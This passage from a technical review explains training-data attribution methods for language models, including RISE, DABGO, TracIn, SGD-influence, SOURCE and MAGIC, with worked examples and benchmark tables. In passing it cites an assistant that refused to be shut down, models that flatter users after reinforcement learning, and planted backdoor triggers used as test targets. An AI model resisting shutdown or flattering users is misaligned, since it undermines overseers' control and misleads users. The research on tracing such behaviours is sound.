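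Li and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour. The approximation errors may account for much of the failure, and Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC. When Ruis and colleagues removed fine-tuning documents chosen with EK-FAC and retrained a 7-billion-weight model, its accuracy fell significantly more than after removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. The retraining by Dai and colleagues also suggests that influence functions do not always fail on language models. Still, Li and colleagues' test was an easy one, in which the responsible data were obvious, and a developer should not trust a gradient method until it has passed a test of this kind on the model in question.

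### Using only the output layer

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian and use gradients from the output layer alone. Their method, RISE, relies on the fact that gradients in any linear layer are outer products of two vectors. In the output layer, these are h, the model's last internal vector, and r, its prediction error. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, and "cat" is correct, then r is −0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". Running the model forwards provides both h and r, so RISE does not need to compute gradients through the other layers.

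RISE compares texts in two ways. One compares their errors, r, token by token, which favours texts with the same words. The other multiplies r by the output layer's weights before comparing, so errors on words with similar meanings also count as similar. RISE keeps only the entries of r for the 128 most probable tokens and the correct one, which preserves 99.6 per cent of r's energy. A further random compression makes the stored record up to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, which stores compressed full gradients.

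Ran and colleagues tested how well each method found training texts of a target kind: texts with a planted "Howdy!" trigger, texts from finance or medicine, or high-quality passages among junk. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) for Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights.

| Method | Trigger | Finance or medicine | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
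| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 | 0.737 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 | 0.732 |
| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.912 |

RISE had the best average because it did well on all three tasks, although another method beat it on two of them. It also ran on OLMo-3-32B, where RapidIn ran out of memory. But with a million web documents added to the search, only 5.9 per cent of its top ten results contained the trigger, compared with 3.0 per cent for BM25.

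These figures are weak evidence about causes. Each one averages a test on a model that had trained on the texts and a test on a model that had never seen them, and RISE did almost equally well on both. It recognizes texts that would push the model towards an answer, whether or not the model trained on them. The output layer also holds only part of the signal, typically about 30 per cent of the gradient energy according to Ran and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread roughly evenly across layers, with the more abstract patterns in the middle, so RISE is most likely to miss the thematic links that they found in large models.

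### Training on the generated text

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question around and ask how the model's loss on each training text would change if the model had trained on its own answer. Their method, DABGO, has three steps:

1. Take ten gradient steps that make the generated text more likely, which gives one altered model.
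2. Return to the original weights and take ten steps that make the text less likely, which gives another.
3. Measure the loss on every training text under both models, and rank the texts by the absolute difference.

The reversal makes sense because, when the behaviour is a loss, swapping the query and the training example in the influence formula gives the same result, at least for small changes. The method needs no gradients for the training texts, but each new answer requires two new altered models and two passes over the data.

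Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models. They adapted the one-step test that TrackStar's developers had used, measuring the relative change in the probability of the generated text after one training step on each method's top-ranked texts. With ten Wikipedia texts, the change was 78 per cent for DABGO, 57 per cent for BM25, and 9 per cent for both TrackStar and random texts. With only the top text, BM25 did better than DABGO, at 159 per cent against 134. They also tested how well the methods traced style in a model trained on novels and other books. With 20 texts, DABGO reached 471 per cent and the next-best method, an embedding search, reached 259.

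The comparison favours DABGO because this measure resembles DABGO's own procedure and because TrackStar was run without its correction for features that the queries share. Retraining without the selected texts gives better evidence, though for only four generated texts. It raised the loss on the generated text more for DABGO's selections than for any other method's. Ranking by absolute difference also doesn't show whether a training text made the answer more or less likely.

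### Why the last checkpoint has no dates

All these scores depend on the final weights and the words of a training text, but not on the step at which the model was trained on it. Two identical pages therefore receive the same score, even if the model learned a fact from the first and gained almost nothing from the second.

The final gradient can also be a poor measure of how an example changed the model during training. Suppose a model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.1 when it first read a page, and 0.99 at the end of training. The error on that token has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.01, so the token contributes much less to the page's final gradient. Deng and colleagues list this among the known problems with influence functions, which tend to rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. A page the model learned thoroughly can therefore score lower than one it never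 fully learned. Scaling gradients to length 1 removes the difference in size, but doesn't recover the gradient from the earlier step.

Separate training stages cause a further problem, because the derivation assumes one loss and one minimum. Fine-tuning a model on dialogues moves its weights away from those that pretraining reached, so the final weights do not minimize the pretraining loss. Ruis and colleagues worked around this by taking the query gradients from the fine-tuned model, and the curvature and document gradients from the pretrained one. This calculation assumes that fine-tuning does not affect how pretraining influences carry through to the final model, and it gives the fine-tuning data no score.

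Grosse and colleagues likewise traced answers from a fine-tuned assistant using pretrained models. They say that their results show which texts helped make the model able to give an answer before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that answer rather than another. For the assistant that refused to be shut down, the science-fiction scene may explain how a model could produce such a reply. The calculation leaves out the fine-tuning updates, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning made the reply more likely or failed to suppress it.

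## Following the training run step by step

Trajectory methods recover some of the timing information that a final checkpoint lacks. The simplest method adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints, and the most exact one differentiates through the whole training run. A run of two updates is enough to show why their results differ.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and the loss on an example is half the squared distance between θ and the example's target. The gradient is θ minus the target, and the curvature is always 1. The weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. The model trains first on example A, which has a target of 2, and then on example B, which has a target of 4.

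On A, the gradient is 0 − 2 = −2, so θ rises by 1, to 1. On B, the gradient is 1 − 4 = −3, so θ rises by 1.5, to 2.5. The test example has a target of 3, so its loss is 4.5 at the start, 2 after A and 0.125 after B.

Rerunning the training with examples left out gives their true effects. Without A, the update on B starts from θ = 0 with a gradient of −4, so θ ends at 2 and the test loss is 0.5, a rise of 0.375. Without B, θ ends at 1 and the loss rises by 1.875. Without either, θ stays at 0 and the loss rises by 4.375.

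The separate effects add up to only 2.25. When only A is missing, B makes up part of the shortfall because θ is further from B's target, which makes the gradient larger. This can't happen when B is missing too. The loss also grows with the square of the distance, so each further unit of shortfall raises the loss by more than the last.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True rise in test loss without the example | 0.375 | 1.875 |
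| SGD-influence | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fall in test loss during the example's own update | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| TracIn | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient product at the end of training | −0.25 | 0.75 |

A positive score means the example helped, and a negative score means it did harm. A has a negative score only in the last row. By the end of training, θ has moved past A's target of 2, so another update on A would pull it back, away from the test target of 3. The score of −0.25 is correct for one more update on A but has the wrong sign for the update that took place. For B, the end product equals the SGD-influence score only because the step size is 0.5.

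### TracIn: adding up gradient products

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts by crediting each training example with the fall in test loss during every update that uses it. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over the run. In the worked example, the credits are 2.5 and 1.875, which add up to 4.375.

This ideal version has two practical problems. It needs the test example before training starts, and it needs updates on one example at a time, because there is no obvious way to divide a fall in loss among the members of a batch. TracIn therefore replaces each fall with a first-order estimate:

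TracIn(z, test) = Σ (η/b)·∇L(test)·∇L(z)

The sum runs over the updates that used example z, with both gradients computed at the weights before each update. η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The formula gives 0.5 × (−3) × (−2) = 3 for A and 0.5 × (−2) × (−3) = 3 for B. Both estimates are too high because the formula assumes that the test loss keeps falling at its initial rate throughout the step. Real updates are usually much smaller, which reduces this error. For a handwritten-digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss at each update.

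The other discrepancy would remain no matter how small the steps were. The update on A lowered the test loss by 2.5, yet removing A raises the final loss by only 0.375, because B would have produced most of the same reduction. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* explains, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the model changes during training, whereas most other methods define influence by changing the training set. TracIn divides the learning that took place among the training examples and does not estimate what would have happened without one of them.

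Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage when a dataset contains copies, because the leave-one-out effect of every copy can be zero. The ideal version assigns most of the credit to the page that enters training at step 1,000, rather than to the identical page at step 9,000, which fits the ordinary idea that the model learned the fact at step 1,000.

Unfortunately, the version that people use loses this property. Following every update is impractical, so TracInCP works from k saved checkpoints:

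TracInCP(z, test) = Σ ηᵢ·∇L(test, θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

The method computes a gradient product for every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when the model read the example. The two identical pages therefore receive equal scores again, and so would a third copy that was never in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score measures the effect an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. They consider this an improvement in one sense, because the order of the data would change in another run. But it is a drawback for an investigator who wants to know what one page did to one model.

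TracInCP is still useful for finding errors in a dataset. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image tends to score high because the model learns the wrong label mostly from that image. The first fifth of the ranking contained over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50 per cent for influence functions and another method, although all three used only the last layer of the network.

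The choice of checkpoints mattered too. Mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at the 30th checkpoint, and trucks at the 150th, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one. Late in training the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are small, so checkpoints from when the loss is falling quickly are more informative.

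### SGD-influence: carrying a removal forward

TracIn doesn't follow an example's effect beyond the update that uses it. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, followed the effect of removing an example through every later update. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the plain form of training, in which each step is the batch gradient multiplied by the learning rate. They imagined a second run with the same starting weights and the same batches, but with one example left out, and defined that example's SGD-influence as the difference between the two runs' weights.

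Suppose the example appears once, at step s, with gradient g. Leaving it out changes the weights by (η/b)·g at that step. At the next step, the two runs have slightly different weights and therefore slightly different gradients. To first order, the difference in gradients is the Hessian H multiplied by the difference in weights, so the gap between the runs is multiplied by (I − ηH). The same happens at every later step. After T steps,

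change in weights ≈ (ηₛ/b)·(I − η₍T−1₎H₍T−1₎) ⋯ (I − η₍s+1₎H₍s+1₎)·g

The predicted change in test loss is the inner product of this change with the gradient of the test loss at the end of training. If the example appears several times, the effects add up.

In the worked example, leaving out A changes θ by 0.5 × (−2) = −1 at the first step. The update on B multiplies this gap by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the predicted final θ is 0.5 lower, which is exactly right. The test gradient at the end is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the predicted rise in loss is 0.25. The true rise is 0.375. The prediction is 0.125 too low because the test loss is curved and rises faster as θ moves away from 3. Leaving out B lowers the final θ by 1.5, and this error grows to 1.125.

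The factors also determine which effects last. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the gap by 0.99, so almost nothing remains after 1,000 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, about 99 per cent remains after the same number of steps. Where the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and the gap grows. An early example can therefore have a lasting effect along flat directions of the loss, but almost none along sharply curved ones, where later training shrinks the gap.

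Calculating this product separately for every training example would be very slow. Hara and colleagues instead work backwards from the test gradient, which they call u:

1. Start at the last update with u equal to the test gradient.
2. For each example in that batch, take the inner product of u with the example's gradient and multiply it by η/b. This is the example's score.
3. Replace u with u − ηHu and move back one update.

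In the worked example, u starts at −0.5, so B's score is 0.5 × (−3) × (−0.5) = 0.75. Then u becomes −0.25, and A's score is 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.25) = 0.25. A single backward pass scores every training example for one test question without constructing the Hessian, because software can calculate the product Hu directly from gradients.

Unlike an influence function, the method does not require training to have converged. But it needs the weights at every step, and its accuracy is not guaranteed over long runs. For losses that are not bowl-shaped, Hara and colleagues prove only an error bound that can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even with a learning rate that shrinks as the run gets longer. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had used the exact calculation on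 by then had 300,000 weights.

### SOURCE: a few segments in place of every step

Bae, Lin and colleagues reduced the cost by assuming that training changes slowly. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments. Within each one, it treats the average curvature H, the average gradient g of the example and the learning rate η as constant. A segment of K steps then contains K identical factors, whose product is close to a matrix exponential:

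S = (I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH)

S describes how much of an earlier change survives the segment. The effect of leaving the example out during the segment itself is

r = (1/N)·(I − exp(−ηKH))·H⁻¹·g

where N is the number of training examples. To get the change in the final weights, the method multiplies each segment's r by the S of every later segment and adds up the results. With three segments, the total is S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃.

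The formula for r shows how the learning rate η and number of steps K determine the appropriate amount of damping in an influence function, which is otherwise hard to choose. In a direction with curvature c, r multiplies the gradient by (1 − exp(−ηKc))/c, leaving aside the 1/N. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is 0.1 for a curvature of 10 and about 10 for a curvature of 0.001. An influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives almost the same two values. Besides making the Hessian invertible, damping therefore approximates the effect of stopping training before the parameters could move far along the flat directions. Bae and colleagues conclude that an influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment.

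Most of the experiments used three segments, with two checkpoints in each, and an EK-FAC approximation of the curvature. Using six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary EK-FAC calculation. A version that needs less compute averages the weights within each segment first, so the compute it needs depends on the number of segments.

The researchers tested SOURCE with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of retraining on random subsets of the training data. Each prediction is the sum of the scores the method gives to the examples in the subset. The models had between 560,000 and 120 million weights. With a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC. When the researchers averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE came first on every task except CIFAR-10.

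SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions of influence functions fail. On two tasks, the researchers corrupted part of the data and stopped training after three passes, before the models had converged. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten in the earlier experiments. In another test, the researchers trained a model on digits rotated by four different angles, then on digits at a fifth angle, and asked which first-stage images affected the final model's results at the fifth angle. SOURCE can estimate this by multiplying the first stage's r by the second stage's S, whereas an influence function cannot separate the two stages. A different calculation estimates the effect of a whole stage at once.

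SOURCE averages over the possible positions of an example within a segment of the training run and ignores the exact step at which it appeared. Two identical pages from the same segment therefore receive the same score. This makes SOURCE better suited to questions about similar training runs than to questions about the order of events in one run.

SOURCE's assumptions may also fit some models badly. Liu and colleagues compared several methods' predictions with the results of leaving single examples out of a run. On GPT-2, SOURCE scored 0.77 and the EK-FAC version in the same software library scored 0.68. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, SOURCE scored 0.28, while EK-FAC scored 0.43 and took about a sixth of the time. Following the training run more closely doesn't guarantee a better result if the approximation is poor.

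### MAGIC: the exact derivative of a run

A training run is a long computation, so in principle software can differentiate it like any other. Ilyas and Engstrom do this with MAGIC. They give each training example a weight w in the loss, normally 1, and calculate the derivative of the final behaviour f with respect to every w. If s is the full state of training at each step, including the optimizer's memory, and h is the rule that produces the next state, then

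df/dw = Σ (∂f/∂s₍t+1₎)·(∂hₜ/∂w)

Each term is the effect of the example weights at step t on the next state, multiplied by the effect of that state on the final behaviour. As with SGD-influence, the calculation runs backwards from the end of training. For plain SGD, the two methods give the same derivative when the Hessian is exact, so MAGIC would also score A at 0.25 and B at 0.75. MAGIC has the advantage of differentiating whatever update rule the developer used, including momentum and the running averages in Adam.

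The REPLAY algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues supplies the training states in reverse order. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding errors, because, unlike SOURCE, it does not approximate the states or the curvature.

Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC in April 2025 and tested it by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining with everything else fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with a LoRA adapter, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas the researchers had to rescale scores from TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same chart. Quirke and colleagues later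 repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own software and got comparable scores.

These results show that a derivative can predict the effect of small removals very well. The prediction gets worse as more data is removed, because the method extends a straight line from the original run. In the worked example, it predicts that removing both A and B will raise the loss by 1, but the loss actually rises by 4.375. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise found lower correlations when they removed 20 per cent of the data than when they removed 1 per cent. The method also does not solve the problem of duplicates, because two pages that state the same fact can both have small derivatives.

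MAGIC works only if two conditions hold. The first is smoothness, which means that training responds roughly in proportion to small changes. Ordinary training often lacks this property, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives could even be infinite. To measure smoothness, they train a model three times: on the original data, on data shifted by one small step, and on data shifted by two steps in the same direction. They then check whether each weight moves the same way at both steps.

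Larger batches, wider layers, a smaller final output and normalization before each activation function all made an image classifier's training smoother. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. With Adam, a developer can add a small constant inside the square root by which the optimizer divides each step, which keeps the slope of the square root from becoming infinite at zero. Quirke and colleagues describe the results as sensitive to the constant's value.

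Training a model for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution also tends to make the rest of the run smooth enough. The data from those steps receive no scores, which matters little in fine-tuning but is a drawback if the goal is to find out what the model learned first.

The second condition is fixed randomness, as in any single-model attribution. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes using MAGIC to measure the influence of 72 documents in fine-tuning. A pilot study suggested that scores from one seed could contain noise that MAGIC's own validation did not reveal, so the researchers repeated the calculation with five seeds for each of two sets of questions. If a document matters under only one seed, it is weak support for a general claim about that kind of text.

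MAGIC also does well over parts of pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested it on selected stretches of training in models with 86 million and 152 million weights, and reports an LDS of between 0.57 and 0.99. Gradient products at one checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21 on the same removals. This is a weak baseline for comparison, but SOURCE and TrackStar produced no scores within the computing budget. In these models, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with every step backwards, which compounds to roughly a 50- to 150-fold increase over a thousand steps. This growth is why the method breaks down over full pretraining runs.

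### Three kinds of error

MAGIC avoids most approximations, but each question costs as much as several training runs. Cheaper trajectory methods accept some error in return for speed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined how large that error is and where it comes from. They divided it into three kinds:

- Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, such as the wrong optimizer or learning rate schedule.
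- Algorithm errors come from approximations in the method, mainly the straight-line estimate of how a small change spreads through later updates.
- System errors come from rounding and from operations that GPUs do not repeat exactly. These were small, and they affect retraining as well.

They measured all three against a strict standard, rerunning training for each selected example with that example removed from one update and everything else unchanged.

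The largest configuration error came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain SGD, but most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay term. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients, m, and of their squares, v, and divides m by the square root of v to get the step. On the first update, this division almost completely cancels the size of the gradient. If one example supplies half of the gradient for a weight, removing it halves the step in plain SGD but barely changes the step in AdamW. A method that assumes SGD would therefore overestimate the example's effect.

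The researchers' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the weights, m and v through later updates. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW. The first two models are small image classifiers, trained once on a tenth of the MNIST set of handwritten digits.

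| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
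| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every row. The largest relative gain, 500 per cent, means little because the score rose only from almost nothing to 0.09. The GPT-2 results matter more because the correlation nearly doubled at each learning rate and ended high enough to be useful.

Within each model, the scores rise as the learning rate falls. A larger step moves the weights further from the point where the straight-line estimate was accurate, so each update adds more error, and these errors accumulate over later updates. In the two image classifiers, scores were least accurate for examples from early in training. For examples used just before the end, AdamW-influence ranked the members of each batch almost perfectly, even at the highest of the three learning rates.

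Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's score without retraining. On the image classifiers, the estimated and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. An investigator could use these estimates to set aside the least reliable scores, although nobody has yet shown that the formula works on a language model.

They used the scores to select training data during a run, estimating how much each example would help some number of steps later. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but also adds error. Of the horizons they tried for the simple network, the best was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

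These findings favour tracing short fine-tuning runs with low learning rates over tracing early pretraining, but they come from small experiments. The Llama run made 64 updates, using 512 examples in batches of eight. Its learning rate was set to rise gradually over the first 100 updates, so training ended before the rate reached the value in the table. To save memory, the researchers also tracked only small random samples of Llama's weights, which may partly explain its lower scores.

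### Many questions from fewer replays

MAGIC scores every training example for one question in a single replay, so it is the better choice for an investigator with one puzzling answer and a million documents. If the investigator instead has one suspect document and a thousand questions, retraining once without that document is better because it shows the effect of the removal on every question.

Each question needs its own replay because the backward pass starts from that question's gradient. At each step, the pass carries one list of numbers, which describes how the final answer to that question depends on the current state. Each replay takes as much computing as three to five training runs, so 500 questions would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

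The pass can, however, start from several behaviours added together. Because differentiation is linear, starting from the sum of 500 gradients gives the exact derivative of the summed behaviour. A developer who wants to know which training examples made a model refuse more often could trace the average loss on 500 refusals with one replay, though the result would not show which examples affected which refusal.

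*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) recovers approximate scores for each question from a limited number of mixtures. The model with one weight shows why this is possible. For the test target of 3, the scores of A and B were 0.25 and 0.75. For a test target of 1, the final gradient is 1.5 instead of −0.5, which multiplies both scores by −3, to −0.75 and −2.25. Every test question gives a multiple of the same pair, so one replay is enough for all of them. A real model has far more than one such pattern, but many questions may still share a smaller number of patterns.

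The method repeats three steps until it has used up its budget of replays:

1. Choose a mixture of questions, combine their gradients in those proportions, and run one replay. This gives a list of scores, one for each training example.
2. Run a derivative forwards through training, changing the weight of each example slightly in proportion to its score in that list. The resulting change in the final model shows how strongly each question's unknown scores overlap with the list.
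3. Update the estimate for each question to the closest combination of the lists measured so far.

The forward pass in step 2 uses an observation from Gunn (2026), *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. A forward pass gives the effect of one mixture of examples on every question, whereas a backward pass gives the effect of every example on one mixture of questions. Gunn uses forward derivatives in his own scheme to predict what a model would do if it were trained without a chosen subset of its data. The extra computing and storage grow roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about four times as much of both. His proof assumes that training is stable in a certain sense, and so far he has checked this assumption only in minimal experiments on a very small model.

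Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is meant to recover the full table of scores with the smallest total squared error, so it picks the directions in which the questions' gradients vary most. SPELL is meant to predict the results of retraining, and it divides each question by the estimated size of its scores so that all questions count equally. The table shows how well each method predicted the effects of removing 1 per cent of the data, using 500 questions. TinyStories is a set of short stories on which the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 92 million weights.

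| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | TinyStories, 50 replays | TinyStories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random mixtures | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| First questions only | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a fifth of the replays, SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's score. MAGE did slightly worse than random mixtures here, even though it recovered the table of scores with less error than any other practical method. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE's overall error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL.

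The two results are compatible because some questions have much larger influence scores than others. In a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 questions, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for over 99 per cent of the total squared size. MAGE's total error can therefore be small if it is accurate on those questions, even if it is inaccurate on the rest. With 500 replays for the 1,000 questions, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 for the quarter with the largest scores but only 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. SPELL's results were more even, at 0.76 and 0.59. The exact scores gave 0.92 and 0.88, so the small effects were also predictable when measured exactly.

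A developer can check for this imbalance before running any replays by comparing the sizes of the questions' gradients in the finished model. In both experiments, gradient size ranked the questions almost exactly as the size of their influence scores did, with a correlation above 0.99. SPELL can give a rough picture of hundreds of answers using a fraction of the compute that exact replays need. Its loss of accuracy is hard to justify for a few important answers, such as a harmful reply under investigation, when there is enough compute to run an exact replay for each one.

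## Assigning a behaviour to a training stage

A developer who only needs to know which stage to repair can do without scores for individual examples. The method that takes the least compute is to save a checkpoint at the end of each stage and run the same test on all of them, which requires no gradients or retraining. If a model flatters its users in 5 per cent of answers after pretraining, 8 per cent after fine-tuning and 40 per cent after reinforcement learning, the last stage looks responsible.

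### Comparing checkpoints

The checkpoints have to come from a model that shows the behaviour. *Not X, but When* (2026) looked for an overused Mandarin construction in 12 open checkpoints from five model families. They included base models, versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and, for two families, versions after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. Commercial models reached through an API used the construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of the open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, so comparing their stages could reveal little about the stage at which the commercial models acquired it.

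The prompt also has to stay the same across checkpoints. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on norm-breaking advice, which shifted the reasons the models gave for their choices from safety towards self-interest. A system prompt could suppress this pattern or bring it out, so a change of prompt between two checkpoints could be mistaken for an effect of training.

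Even with identical prompts, a base model may fail a test because it doesn't know the format. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore began every training sequence with supervised fine-tuning, because its tests required the model to reply with an option number. Averages over many prompts can also hide differences. *TuCo* (2025) instead measures how much fine-tuning contributed to each response.

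### What a later stage inherits

A fair comparison can still understate an earlier stage's contribution. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, OLMo-7B scored 0.04 before instruction tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5-11B went from −0.03 to 0.50. Comparing only these checkpoints would suggest that instruction tuning created each model's bias.

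The researchers then swapped the two instruction datasets, fine-tuning each pretrained model on the data normally used for the other, with three random seeds for each combination. Most of the OLMo models stayed negative on this measure and most of the T5 models stayed positive, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Across 32 biases, grouping the models by pretrained model also separated them better than grouping them by instruction data. The silhouette score, a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for pretrained model and 0.028 for instruction data.

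Both figures are low, so the groups overlap a good deal. The two pretrained models also differ in architecture as well as data. A second pair, Llama-2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that instruction tuning made the biases visible and the pretrained model largely determined their direction.

Reinforcement learning depends on earlier stages in a more obvious way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, explains that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. In one case, it had no successful attempts to reinforce until a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples enabled the model to produce some.

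Suppose a skill scores 0 after pretraining, 0.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.8 after reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning alone would have left it at 0. Comparing successive checkpoints attributes 0.1 to fine-tuning and 0.7 to reinforcement learning. But without fine-tuning the final score would have been 0, so its counterfactual effect is 0.8. The effect of reinforcement learning is still 0.7, because skipping the last stage leaves the model at the previous checkpoint. The two counterfactual effects add up to 1.5, almost twice the final score, because each includes the 0.7 gain that requires both stages.

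A developer can measure this dependence by branching training from a single checkpoint. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trains copies of one pretraining checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with the two in sequence.

### The same stages in a different order

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three base models on survey questions that two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, they applied DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

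On questions that the training data covered, the models generally favoured the majority group by more than its share of the data. This exaggeration was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and remained strong when GRPO came first. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly identical, so the answers' rewards hardly differ and give GRPO little signal to train on. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, so it works as usual after GRPO.

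The model's starting point also mattered. The researchers gave eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, from almost always choosing the Republican answer to almost always choosing the Democratic one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to neutral, while DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. For some versions, no mixture restored neutrality in sequences that included GRPO. A description of DPO's effect is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the model had already learned and what training came next.

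### Skipping a stage on paper

The stage score of Zhang and colleagues, which they call the AA-Score (for accountability attribution), estimates a stage's effect within one particular sequence. They define the effect of a stage S on a test example x as

effect = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here θ denotes the final weights, and γ measures the behaviour, usually as the log-probability of the correct answer. In the second term, the weights and optimizer state stay fixed during S, and all updates outside S still happen.

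The estimator has four steps:

1. For each update in the stage, record the change it made. The weights changed by −η·v(t+1), and the accumulated gradient changed by v(t+1) − v(t).
2. Carry both changes through every later update, using the rules below.
3. Take the inner product of the remaining change in the weights with the gradient of γ at the end of training.
4. Add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

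If Δθ and Δv are the two changes, each later update turns them into

new Δθ = (I − η(H + λI))·Δθ − η·μ·Δv

new Δv = (H + λI)·Δθ + μ·Δv

This extends the propagation in SGD-influence to momentum and weight decay. Momentum can account for most of an update's effect. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the momentum coefficient μ is 0.9, there is no weight decay, and the loss is flat after the update. Starting from v = 0, an update with a gradient of 1 moves the weight by −0.1 immediately. The accumulated gradient v then moves it by −0.09, −0.081 and so on, and the total approaches −1. A method that ignored momentum would find only a tenth of this effect.

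The first two steps do not involve the test example, so a developer can do them once and reuse the result for any number of questions.

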